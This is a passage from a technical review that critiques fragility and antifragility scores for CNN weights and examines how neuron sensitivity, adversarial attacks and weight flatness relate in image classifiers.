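They called the other kernels "null", and in places "robust". In the doctoral thesis *Fragility, Robustness, and Antifragility in Deep Neural Networks*, Pravin (2023) renamed them "non-fragile" and defined a non-fragile neuron as one whose perturbation does not reduce the network's performance, which may stay about the same or rise.

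The test does not quite match that definition. Suppose the intact network scores 76%, the average over all removals is 75.3%, and the network scores 75.5% without a certain kernel. The test classes this kernel as non-fragile, although removing it lowered the score by half a percentage point. Applying the definition literally would mean comparing 75.5% with the intact network's 76%.

Because the test compares each result with the average, it also finds at least one fragile kernel unless every removal gives exactly the same accuracy. A kernel's label can change when only another kernel's result changes. If removing each of a layer's four kernels in turn gives accuracies of 75.0%, 75.2%, 75.4% and 70.0%, the average is 73.9% and only the fourth kernel is fragile. If removing the fourth kernel gave 75.6% instead, the average would rise to 75.3% and the first two kernels would become fragile.

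Small differences in accuracy can decide whether a kernel is labelled fragile, non-fragile or antifragile. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs (passes through the training images), accuracy after removal ranges from roughly 74% to 77%. For ResNet-18 on MNIST, it ranges from about 99.0% to 99.5% across five stages of training, a difference of about 50 of the 10,000 test images. An accuracy of 75% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points, although using the same images for every removal cancels some of this error. A kernel just below the average could easily get a different label with a new set of test images.

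Other kernels stand out more clearly. Pravin repeated the test after 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100 epochs and found that some kernels were fragile every time. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the plotted accuracies range from about 50% to 75%, so a few removals probably did serious damage. In one ResNet-50, 37% of the kernels, or about 24 of 64, were fragile. (The researchers give this figure for an MNIST network in one place and a CIFAR-10 network in another.) Since fewer than half of that network's results were below average, a minority of especially bad ones must be pulling the average down.

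On CIFAR-10, the larger ResNets had more fragile kernels. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn the important features faster. But the count is relative to each network's own average, so it depends on how the results are spread around that average. It does not show that removing a kernel does more damage in a larger network.

Testing kernels one at a time also misses redundancy. If two kernels detect the same edge, the network may do well with either one removed but badly with both removed, and the test would class both as non-fragile. The researchers tested only single removals and noted that removing several neurons would need a different method.

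### Synaptic filters and the parameter score

Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, extended the analysis to every convolutional and fully connected layer and added the third label, "antifragile". They set individual weights to zero according to their value, instead of removing whole kernels. They called this synaptic filtering, after the connections between nerve cells, and used three filters.

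| Filter | Weights it sets to zero | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass | All weights at or below the threshold | Most negative first |
| Low-pass | All weights at or above the threshold | Most positive first |
| Pulse | Weights in a narrow window around the threshold | One window at a time, with the others intact |

The threshold moves across the full range of weights in 25 equal steps. The range covers one layer's weights for a local score and the whole network's weights for a global score.

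The filters use the sign of a weight as well as its size, unlike the usual pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero first. The classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) scores 1.5 on the input (1, 1, 1). The high-pass filter removes −1 first, which raises the score to 2.5, and then 0.5, which lowers it to 2. The low-pass filter removes 2 first, which lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the answer to "no". Pruning by size would remove 0.5 first. A real layer can also look tolerant under one filter and sensitive under another. In Pravin's thesis, the ResNets kept more of their accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the low-pass filter than under the high-pass filter when few weights remained.

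At each threshold, Pravin and colleagues measure the filtered network's accuracy and divide it by the intact network's accuracy, which gives the scaled accuracy. They compare it with a baseline in which accuracy falls in proportion to the weights removed. If 30% of a layer's weights are gone, for example, the baseline is 0.70. The parameter score is

r = sum over all thresholds of (scaled accuracy − share of weights retained) × step

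where the step is 0.04, since the 25 steps cover a range scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is roughly the area between the accuracy curve and the baseline. A layer is fragile if r is below −ε, robust if r is between −ε and +ε, and antifragile if r is above +ε. Here ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses, with no connection to the ε of an attack, and Pravin and colleagues mention ±2% as an example. With a tolerance of zero, hardly any layer could be robust, because its score would have to be exactly zero. In the thesis, the printed definitions subtract the accuracy from the baseline instead, which would reverse the labels. The order in the 2023 paper agrees with the descriptions in words.

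Here is a small example with five thresholds and a step of 0.2.

| Share of weights retained | Scaled accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

The gaps add up to 0.48, and multiplying by 0.2 gives r = +0.096. With a tolerance of 0.02, the layer counts as antifragile, even though every removal left the network less accurate than the intact one.

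Pravin and colleagues calculated such scores for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two small networks, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet V2. They trained the networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They trained each network for 100 epochs, tested it every ten epochs, and averaged the results over three separately trained copies. They also calculated the scores on images attacked with FGSM, at a strength that roughly halved each network's accuracy.

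The first convolutional layer and the last linear layer, which produces the class scores, were consistently fragile on both clean and attacked images. The first-layer result agrees with Cheney and colleagues' finding on AlexNet. The other layers varied more. ResNet-18 had antifragile layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 had them on all three datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, ShuffleNet as a whole went from fragile to antifragile during training, while SqueezeNet's score approached zero. A layer's label therefore applies only to a particular stage of training.

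Pravin and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from −0.5 to 0.5 before reporting them. If the rescaling moves the lowest score to −0.5 and the highest to 0.5, it can change a score's sign. For example, if the raw scores ran from 0.05 to 0.45, a layer at 0.10 would end up at −0.375 and count as fragile, although it had beaten the baseline.

### The choice of baseline

Pravin and colleagues used a falling baseline because a network with all its weights at zero cannot match the intact network. Against a fixed baseline, almost any layer would look fragile once the filter had removed enough of it. The proportional baseline describes a layer in which every weight contributes equally, so a positive score means that the tested layer kept more accuracy than such a layer would. This is a measure of redundancy, whereas Taleb and Douady's antifragility requires a benefit from stress.

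"Robust" also has a different meaning here. A layer with a score of zero follows the baseline on average, so its accuracy may fall by half when it loses half its weights. If a layer's weights made no difference, the scaled accuracy in the example would stay at 1 and the score would be +0.6. That layer would be perfectly robust in the everyday sense, but the score would class it as strongly antifragile. Most of AlexNet's layers would probably be classed as antifragile too, since the network kept over 70% of its performance with under 30% of the connections in any one layer above the second, which is more than 0.4 above the baseline.

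Comparison with the intact network reverses the result of the worked example. The gaps become −0.02, −0.10, −0.60, −0.90 and −0.90, which add up to −2.52, so the score is −0.504 and the layer is fragile. Ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) used the intact network as the baseline in *Fragile, Robust, and Antifragile*, which extended the scheme to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. They later withdrew the paper pending a review of attribution and overlap with Pravin and colleagues' work, according to their withdrawal notice.

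The layer in the example also looks fragile by Taleb and Douady's criterion. Suppose the filter removes either 30% or 70% of the weights, with equal probability. The average scaled accuracy is (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65. If it removes either 5% or 95%, the average is (0.98 + 0.10)/2 = 0.54. Both cases remove 50% of the weights on average, but accuracy falls further when the amount removed varies more. The coffee cup is fragile in the same way, since it withstands small knocks but breaks in a fall. Any accuracy curve that is concave from full accuracy down to zero lies above the straight-line baseline and gets a positive score, so a network can count as antifragile under the 2023 scheme because its curve has the shape that Taleb and Douady associate with fragility.

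The lecture slides *Fragility, robustness, and antifragility in deep neural networks* (Ojha, 2024) describe antifragile parameters as ones whose perturbation improves performance. That description is correct when filtering raises accuracy above the intact network's, which Pravin and colleagues note sometimes happens. But a positive score can also come from a slow decline in accuracy, so it does not identify these cases. Real improvements occur at thresholds where the scaled accuracy exceeds 1.

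The baseline also doesn't account for guessing. It falls to zero, but a network that always answers "frog" still gets a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images right. If the intact network has an accuracy of 80%, guessing gives a scaled accuracy of 0.125. Thresholds that leave the layer nearly empty then add to the score even if the network has stopped working. In the worked example, if 0.10 is the level of guessing, the last two rows contribute 0.03 of the 0.096.

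### Importance and vulnerability

In everyday use, a fragile part is one that breaks easily, but both removal tests are used to find parts that the network needs. A bridge falls without its main support, yet that support may be the hardest part to damage. Ojha's slides describe fragile parameters as important to performance and likely to contain useful information, and also present the method as a way to find the components that are vulnerable to attack. The claim about vulnerability needs evidence that attacks affect those components more than others, which a removal test cannot provide.

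The three-weight classifier shows that a weight's importance under removal can differ from its sensitivity to small changes. Removing the first weight, 2, flips the answer on the input (1, 1, 1), while removing the third, 0.5, does not, so the first is more important by that measure. But the two are equally sensitive to small changes, since lowering either by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. Removing the first weight has a larger effect because it changes that weight by 2, whereas removing the third changes it by only 0.5. If the third input were 10, a small change to the third weight would shift the score ten times as much as the same change to the first.

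The size of the change also matters in a deep network, because the loss can curve sharply between a trained weight and zero. Small shifts in a weight may do little harm while removing it does severe harm, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues' worst-case shifts measure the response to small changes near the trained weights, while kernel removal measures the response to one large change in a fixed direction. Neither result can substitute for the other, and neither directly measures the response to changes in the input.

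Even as a measure of importance, a layer's score is hard to apply to single weights. The high-pass filter may remove thousands of weights between one threshold and the next, and they stay removed. If accuracy drops at the tenth threshold, the weights removed there may be important in themselves, or they may matter only because weights removed at the fifth are gone. The pulse filter avoids this problem by putting the other weights back, but Pravin and colleagues base their global scores on the high-pass filter. A layer that they label antifragile can therefore contain some weights whose removal would sharply reduce accuracy.

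### Empty layers that leave accuracy high

Pravin and colleagues noticed that some networks still classified images well after the filter had set every weight in a layer to zero. They attribute this to the batch normalisation layers, which they left unaltered. A completely filtered convolutional layer outputs zero everywhere, but the batch normalisation layer after it still applies its stored mean and standard deviation. If these are 4 and 2, it turns zero into −2 before the scale and shift, so the next layer receives an ordinary-looking number instead of zero.

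That can only be part of the explanation. The number is the same for every image, so it cannot help the network tell a frog from a truck. Information about the image must reach the later layers by another path. In a ResNet, skip connections provide one by carrying each block's input past the block and adding it to the block's output. Pravin and colleagues illustrate the effect with three layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, all of which have a parallel path. Two are inside blocks that have a skip connection around them, and the third is on a skip connection that runs parallel to the block's main layers.

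The same wiring could explain which layers were fragile. In a ResNet, the first convolutional layer and the last linear layer are the only ones with no path around them. All information about the image enters through the first, and the last turns the network's features into class scores. Their fragility may therefore depend as much on their position as on their learned weights. SqueezeNet fits this explanation. Its standard version has neither batch normalisation nor skip connections, and it is the only one of the four networks for which Pravin and colleagues list no clearly antifragile layers. But SqueezeNet also differs from the others in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

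The spacing of the thresholds makes the effect larger. Trained weights usually cluster around zero, with a few far out on either side. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5 and nearly all of them are below 0.1. By the time the high-pass filter's threshold reaches 0.1, which is 60% of the way through the range, the filter has removed almost everything. The layer is nearly empty for the remaining ten steps. If the other paths keep the scaled accuracy at 0.9, those steps add about 10 × 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the score. The layer then looks strongly antifragile mainly because the other paths keep accuracy high without it.

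Batch normalisation can also lower the score, because the output of a partly filtered layer no longer matches the stored averages. Recalculating the averages at each threshold would show how large this effect is. The skip connections would still affect the score, and measuring their effect would require comparing layers with and without a path around them.

### Comparing clean and attacked images

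Pravin and colleagues use a further score to find the parameters that an attack targets. It replaces the proportional baseline with the filtered network's own performance on clean images:

r_ε = sum over all thresholds of (scaled accuracy on attacked images − scaled accuracy on clean images) × step

Each scaled accuracy is the filtered network's accuracy divided by the intact network's accuracy on the same kind of image. Suppose the intact network scores 80% on clean images and 40% on attacked ones, and filtering lowers these to 60% and 36%. The scaled accuracies are 60/80 = 0.75 on clean images and 36/40 = 0.90 on attacked ones. The gap, attacked minus clean, is +0.15, although the filtered network still gets far fewer attacked images right than clean ones. A positive gap means that filtering removed a smaller share of the network's accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones.

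By the formula, r_ε is positive when the filtered network performs better on attacked images. Pravin and colleagues' explanation in words reverses the signs, so that a negative score means better performance on attacked images and a positive score means better performance on clean ones. The thesis contains the same mismatch. Pravin and colleagues also define a fragile parameter in two conflicting ways. When they discuss earlier research, a parameter is fragile if it lowers performance on attacked images compared with clean ones. When they describe their results, it is fragile if filtering it does more harm on clean images than on attacked ones. Their selective retraining freezes the layers with negative scores and updates the rest, so following the formula could mean freezing the opposite set of layers from following the explanation in words.

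The score would be biased even if its sign were clear. When filtering has reduced the network to guessing among ten classes, it classifies about 10% of images correctly, whether they are clean or attacked. In the example above, that is a scaled accuracy of 10/80 = 0.125 on clean images and 10/40 = 0.25 on attacked ones. Every threshold that destroys the network therefore makes scaled accuracy 0.125 higher on attacked images, although a destroyed network has no robustness to measure.

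The attack also favours the filtered networks. Pravin and colleagues computed the adversarial images from the intact network and reused them to test the filtered versions. Filtering changes the gradient, so these images may be less effective against a filtered network, and accuracy on them can hold steady or rise for that reason alone. An attacker with access to the filtered network would compute new images from its weights, so a fair test of whether filtering improves robustness has to do the same at every threshold.

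## Whether adversarial inputs act through the fragile neurons

An attack on the input leaves the weights alone, so it can do harm only by changing the activations that the weights produce. If it mainly changes the activations of the fragile neurons, those are the ones to protect. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* makes this argument for the first convolutional layer:

1. Training spreads information unevenly over a layer's neurons, so some matter more to accuracy than others.
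2. FGSM uses the trained weights to calculate its change to the image, by following the gradient of the loss.
3. The attack should therefore disturb the neurons that matter most to accuracy.
4. Altering the weights so that an attacker has to spread the disturbance over the whole layer should make the network harder to fool.

The removal experiments support the claim that some neurons matter more than others, and the claim about FGSM is true by definition. These two claims don't imply that attacks disturb the important neurons most, and Pravin, Ojha and their co-workers designed a test for this.

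### The adversarial targeting algorithm

The test takes the fragile and non-fragile labels from the removal of single kernels. For a chosen ε, it then does the following with each test image:

1. Make an FGSM version of the image.
2. Run the clean and the attacked image through the first layer, which gives two output maps for each kernel.
3. For each kernel, compute the ℓ2 distance between its two maps.
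4. Average the distances over the fragile kernels and, separately, over the non-fragile ones.
5. If the fragile average is larger, count the image as one that attacks the fragile kernels.

Suppose two fragile kernels have distances of 5 and 3, and three non-fragile kernels have distances of 4, 3 and 2. The fragile kernels average 4 and the non-fragile ones average 3, so the image counts, even though one non-fragile kernel has a larger distance than one of the fragile ones.

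In the ResNet-50 with 37% fragile kernels, the average for the fragile kernels was larger for almost 89% of the images. In the results section, both percentages are for an MNIST network trained for 10 epochs, but in the conclusion they are for a CIFAR-10 network trained for 50 epochs. Pravin repeats both versions in his thesis. The results section also describes the distance as being between the outputs of the original layer and a filtered version of it, whereas the algorithm and the conclusion compare clean and attacked images.

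The 89% should be compared with about 50% rather than 37%, because the test compares averages. If the kernels were labelled at random many times, the "fragile" average would be larger about half the time. Any single labelling could still give a share far from half, because a kernel that moves a lot on one image will probably move a lot on the next. Thousands of images therefore provide much less evidence than thousands of independent comparisons would, and the result is closer to a single comparison between 24 kernels and 40. Drawing 24 kernels at random many times would show how often chance alone produces 89%, but the paper does not report such a check.

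### Kernel size and random noise

The first convolutional layer only multiplies and adds, so the change in a kernel's output depends only on its weights and the change in the image. For example, the weights (4, −2, 1) are double the weights (2, −1, 0.5), so any image change shifts the output of the first kernel twice as much as that of the second. The image change (−0.5, +0.5, −0.5) shifts their outputs by 3.5 and 1.75, and the change (+0.5, +0.5, −0.5) shifts them by 0.5 and 0.25.

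This could produce the 89% without any targeting. A kernel that has learned very little may have weights close to zero. Removing it does no harm, and neither an attack nor random noise can change its output much. A few such kernels among the non-fragile ones would lower that group's average on every image.

Batch normalisation makes the raw distance even harder to interpret. In a standard ResNet, a normalisation layer directly follows the first convolution. Multiplying one kernel's weights by ten, along with the stored mean and standard deviation for its channel, leaves the normalised output practically the same for every image. The network gives the same answers and the same attacks fool it, but the kernel's distance in the targeting algorithm becomes ten times as large. Rescaling enough kernels this way could move the share of counted images towards 0% or 100%.

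Two controls would help. The first is to repeat the test with random noise of the same size as the attack. If the fragile average is also larger for 89% of the noisy images, the result reflects the kernels, not the attack. The second is to correct for size, for example by dividing each kernel's distance under attack by its distance under noise. Neither the 2021 paper nor the thesis chapter based on it reports either control.

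The researchers also found that the share of counted images was higher for larger ε. That is odd for a layer that only multiplies and adds, because FGSM moves each pixel in the same direction whatever the value of ε. Doubling ε therefore doubles every kernel's distance and leaves the comparison between the two averages unchanged. Something else must have caused the increase, perhaps clipping pixels to their valid range. The researchers' plot extends to an ε of about 10, and if pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε above 1 doesn't limit how far a pixel can move within that range.

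### Attacks through neurons the network can spare

Even a well-controlled test might not find attacks concentrated on fragile neurons, because the gradient reflects a neuron's sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from its importance under removal. For example, a network might have two inputs and two ReLU neurons, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and answer "yes" if the score a − 2b is positive. On the input (1.2, 1), a is 2.2, b is 0.2 and the score is 1.8. Removing a lowers the score to −0.4 and changes the answer to "no", so a is fragile. Removing b raises the score to 2.2 and leaves the answer unchanged, so b is non-fragile, even though the score is twice as sensitive to small changes in b as in a.

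To lower the score, FGSM with ε = 0.5 raises x₁ to 1.7 and lowers x₂ to 0.5. The output of a stays at 2.2, but the output of b, the non-fragile neuron, rises to 1.2 and the score falls to −0.2. The attack succeeds entirely through b, whose output counts against the right answer.

Something similar happens in real networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) counted how often each of the 512 channels just before the output layer of a ResNet-18 was active on CIFAR-10 images of one class. A channel counted as active if its average output exceeded 1% of the largest channel's. Under a PGD attack, channels that clean images rarely activated became active much more often, while the most frequently used channels became less active. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorted the same layer's channels by their weight in the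 score of the correct class. Clean images mostly activated channels that raised this score, while attacks tended to amplify channels that lowered it.

Neither group ran removal tests, and both examined the last hidden layer instead of the first. Still, if attacks mainly disturbed the neurons that the network relies on for clean images, they probably would not activate so many channels that the network rarely uses.

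### Starting from the neurons that attacks disturb

Evidence on the other side comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. They first found the neurons that attacks disturb most, then tested how much the network needed them. They defined the sensitivity of neuron m as

σₘ = average over images and positions of |Fₘ(x) − Fₘ(x′)|

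where Fₘ(x) is the neuron's output on the clean image and Fₘ(x′) its output on the attacked one. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive tenth of the neurons by a factor β. Clean accuracy collapsed when β reached about 0.7. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other neurons had little effect.

The neurons that attacks disturb most seem to matter for clean accuracy. But σ measures absolute change, which favours neurons with large outputs, and multiplying a large output by 0.7 also removes more signal. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues corrected for size by dividing the change by the size of the clean output, and they also compared attacks with Gaussian noise. They used both to compare layers, but not to check which neurons within a layer an attack disturbs most. The corrected change grew from layer to layer under attack, whereas under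 noise it peaked at the third layer, dropped, and then rose again.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a neuron's sensitivity was correlated with its importance, meaning its contribution to the wrong class chosen by the attacker. The rank correlation averaged 0.43 over the CIFAR-10 classes, but because of how importance was defined, this figure has little bearing on clean accuracy. In early layers, the most sensitive neurons were largely the same whichever wrong class the attack targeted. They attribute this to weaknesses in how the network detects edges and textures, which all classes share, but a few kernels with large weights could produce the same pattern.

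Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, used a definition that doesn't depend on any particular attack. They measured the smallest change in one neuron's output that makes the network misclassify the image. For a neuron that feeds directly into the class scores, this is

Δ = (score of the correct class − score of the rival) / (weight for the rival − weight for the correct class)

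If the correct class leads by 3, and the neuron's weight is 0.7 for the rival and 0.2 for the correct class, then Δ = 3/0.5 = 6. The most sensitive neurons have the smallest Δ.

They then built attacks that changed the image to move just one chosen neuron by its Δ. On CIFAR-10, with image changes limited to 8/255, attacking the most sensitive neuron of an ordinary VGG-19 made it misclassify 34.1% of images. Trying the 16 most sensitive neurons one at a time raised this to 99.9%, the same as PGD. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, attacking one neuron was enough to cause errors on 98.1% of images.

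Suri and Evans originally planned to remove these neurons. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3, and no amount of removal improved robustness while preserving accuracy. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. The network depended on its sensitive neurons, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, but removing them did not stop attacks from working.

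### Protecting the sensitive neurons

Three studies tested whether protecting selected neurons makes a network more robust. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the outputs of sensitive neurons similar on clean and attacked images. Bai and colleagues reweighted channels by importance, which a small extra classifier learns during training. Yan and colleagues used a related method to suppress channels that count against the network's leading predictions, and tested both channel methods with attacks that could also target the extra classifiers. All the figures below are for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

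| Change to the training | Network and attack | Robust accuracy without it | Robust accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising sensitive neurons | VGG-16, 10-step PGD | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Stabilising all neurons | VGG-16, 10-step PGD | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| Stabilising random neurons | VGG-16, 10-step PGD | 37.4% | 35.5% |
| Bai and colleagues' reweighting | ResNet-18, 100-step adaptive PGD | 44.72% | 43.22% |
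| Yan and colleagues' suppression | ResNet-18, 100-step adaptive PGD | 44.72% | 48.70% |

In Zhang and colleagues' test, stabilising the sensitive neurons gave four points more than stabilising random ones, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. But the gain over plain adversarial training was only about two points. The larger gain in the table came from Yan and colleagues, whose method suppresses unhelpful channels and promotes useful ones. A version that did little except switch off the unhelpful channels raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.64% to 49.87%. Bai and colleagues' method had the same aim but lost its benefit once the attack targeted the added classifiers.

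Suri and Evans also tested a training penalty without adversarial training. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 78.3% for an adversarially trained network. PGD fooled it on 49.5% of images and the adversarially trained network on 50.7%. But the attack on 16 individual neurons fooled the penalty-trained network on 66.9% of images. An attack with such narrow targets shouldn't beat 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts, so gradient masking probably accounts for part of the network's apparent robustness.

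### Attacks on features of the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the weakness to the data, whereas the methods above look for it inside the network. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if the correlation holds under the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training rewards the use of any useful feature, including faint patterns that people cannot see and that a small change can reverse. Neurons that respond to such patterns are therefore a normal result of training.

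Their main experiment tested whether attacks add useful patterns. They took CIFAR-10 training images, used a trained network to perturb each one slightly towards a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify the test images. The new network still scored 43.7%. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also help classify unmodified images.

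This account also explains why adversarial images made for one network often fool another with different weights. If both have learned the same faint patterns, an attack on those patterns works on both. Protecting a few kernels in one network would then do little, because other kernels can pick up the same patterns, and suppressing the patterns altogether would reduce accuracy. Suri and Evans argued that their results contradict this account, because removing sensitive neurons lowered robustness as well as accuracy. That objection is weak, because a network that misclassifies more clean images has fewer correct answers that could survive an attack, and the remaining neurons may respond to the same patterns.

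Preetum Nakkiran raised a better objection in 2019 by constructing adversarial images that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on such images learns nothing useful about ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the example and said that their account doesn't rule out other causes.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results. Training on ordinary adversarial images with random labels gave 62.0% on the normal test set, while training on Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3%. They call the second kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They measured how far an attack shifted the copies' average prediction, then divided that shift by the typical difference between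 clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 points to a bug, while a value near 1 means the copies respond as if the class had really changed, so the attack uses features.

For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the table gives the share of successful PGD attacks that scored below 0.10. It compares ordinary training with SAM, which trains the network to tolerate small shifts in its weights.

| Attack size | Ordinary training | SAM |
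|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs account for most successful attacks only when the attacker can change very little. At the standard limit of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on the undefended network use features. SAM reduced the bugs but did not make the features harder to manipulate. The average change needed was 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. Repairing weights may therefore help against very small attacks but do almost nothing at 8/255.

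After adversarial training, however, bugs made up 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255, so faults specific to one set of weights may matter more in networks that already have a good defence. Crawford and colleagues did not examine single neurons, and their results do not connect these faults with fragile kernels.

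## Whether sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs are the same property

SAM did not make Crawford and colleagues' ResNet-50 harder to fool on average, which would be surprising if sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs were the same property. The two are mathematically connected because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so changing either can have the same effect on the product. But the connection holds for one input at a time and depends on how one measures the size of a weight change.

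### An input change as a weight change

Suppose the first layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, and an attacker adds a change d to the input. The layer then computes W(x + d), which is Wx + Wd. The following change to the weights has exactly the same effect on this input:

ΔW = W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input and xᵀ is the input as a row of numbers, so ΔW is a matrix of the same shape as W. Multiplying ΔW by x gives Wd, because xᵀx equals ‖x‖². The later layers therefore receive the same numbers in both cases, and the network gives the same output whatever its depth.

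For the three-weight classifier (2, −1, 0.5) and the input (1, 1, 1), the FGSM change lowered the score by 1.75, to −0.25. Since ‖x‖² is 3, the formula lowers every weight by 1.75/3, or about 0.58. The new weights, about (1.42, −1.58, −0.08), also give a score of −0.25 on the original input.

The equivalent weight change has length ‖Wd‖/‖x‖. W stretches d by at most its largest singular value, so the weight change as a fraction of that value is no larger than the input change as a fraction of the input. If the network's answer on x stays the same under every first-layer weight change of up to 5% of the largest singular value, it also stays the same under every input change of up to 5% of the length of x. The reverse doesn't always hold, because in a layer with more neurons than inputs, a weight change can produce combinations of outputs that no input change can.

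The formula also assumes that every weight in W can change independently, which is not true of a convolutional layer. A 3-by-3 kernel for colour images has 27 weights but produces about a thousand outputs on a CIFAR-10 picture, so changing the weights cannot, in general, reproduce the separate changes that an attacker can make to those outputs. An attack on even a single image therefore usually has no exact equivalent in the kernel weights of a ResNet's first layer, where Pravin and colleagues looked for fragile kernels.

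Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extended the idea from the first layer to all of a network's weights. They used the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input or each weight. For small changes, they showed that any input change of length γ has a matching weight change no longer than

γ × (largest singular value of the input Jacobian) / (smallest singular value of the weight Jacobian)

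taking the largest such ratio over the data. If the network's outputs respond strongly to the input and only weakly to the weights in some direction, the ratio is large, and a small attack may correspond to a very large weight change. A network would then have to tolerate very large weight changes before this result implied anything about small attacks. Yoo and Yoon also proved the reverse, with the roles of inputs and weights exchanged, and concluded that stability in one space brings stability in the other.

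### One weight change for all inputs

That conclusion needs care because the matching weight change differs for each input. An attacker can choose a new d for every image, but a weight change applies to all images at once.

Suppose the three-weight classifier also has to answer "no" on the input (0, 2, 1), where its score is −1.5. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can raise that score by 1.75 and flip the answer, and can also flip the answer on (1, 1, 1). But the weight change that reproduced the attack on (1, 1, 1) lowers the score on (0, 2, 1) to −3.25, which makes that answer harder to flip. The attacker can change each input separately, whereas a single weight change affects both scores. The shortest weight change that brings both scores to zero is (−2, 1, −0.5), which sets every weight to zero. Its length is 2.29, compared with 0.87 for the shortest change that brings just the score on (1, 1,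 1) to zero.

The same gap appears in the definition of flatness, which describes how little the loss rises when the weights move a given distance. Researchers normally measure flatness on the average loss over many examples. For any set of allowed weight changes Δ,

maximum over Δ of [ average over x of L(w + Δ, x) ] ≤ average over x of [ maximum over Δ of L(w + Δ, x) ]

The left side uses the same weight change for all the examples, and ordinary flatness keeps the left side small. The right side uses the worst weight change for each example separately, and it would have to be small to rule out input attacks. The right side can be much larger than the left. If each of 1,000 images has its own harmful weight change that leaves the other 999 unaffected, no single change raises the average loss much, yet an attacker may be able to fool the network on all 1,000.

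### Rescaling the weights

A second problem arises even with a single input. One example is the network f(x) = a × w × x, whose only parameters are the weights a and w, at the input x = 1. The pairs (a = 3, w = 2) and (a = 0.3, w = 20) both compute 6x, so they give the same answer on every input and the same attacks work on both.

| Change | Output shift with a = 3, w = 2 | Output shift with a = 0.3, w = 20 |
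|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to x | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Add 0.1 to a | 0.2 | 2 |
| Add 0.1 to w | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The second network is ten times as sensitive to a shift in a and a tenth as sensitive to a shift in w, but equally sensitive to the input. In a ReLU network, one can likewise multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any answer. Dinh and colleagues made this argument in 2017 against measures of flatness that use absolute weight changes, since rescaling the weights can make a network look as sharp as one likes.

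In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured how rescaling the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 changes the steepest curvature of its loss. This curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Doubling the weights lowered it from 1,990 to 505, and halving the original weights raised it to 7,936, while robustness stayed the same. These changes match the expected factor of about four, because curvature varies inversely with the square of the weights' scale. Across their networks, this eigenvalue had no correlation with adversarial robustness.

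Measuring changes in relative terms solves this particular problem. In the two-weight example, a 10% change in a, w or x shifts the output of either network by 0.6. Stutz and colleagues therefore limited the change in each layer's weight vector to a fraction of that vector's length, and most later work on flatness and robustness makes a similar correction.

### Flatness in adversarial training

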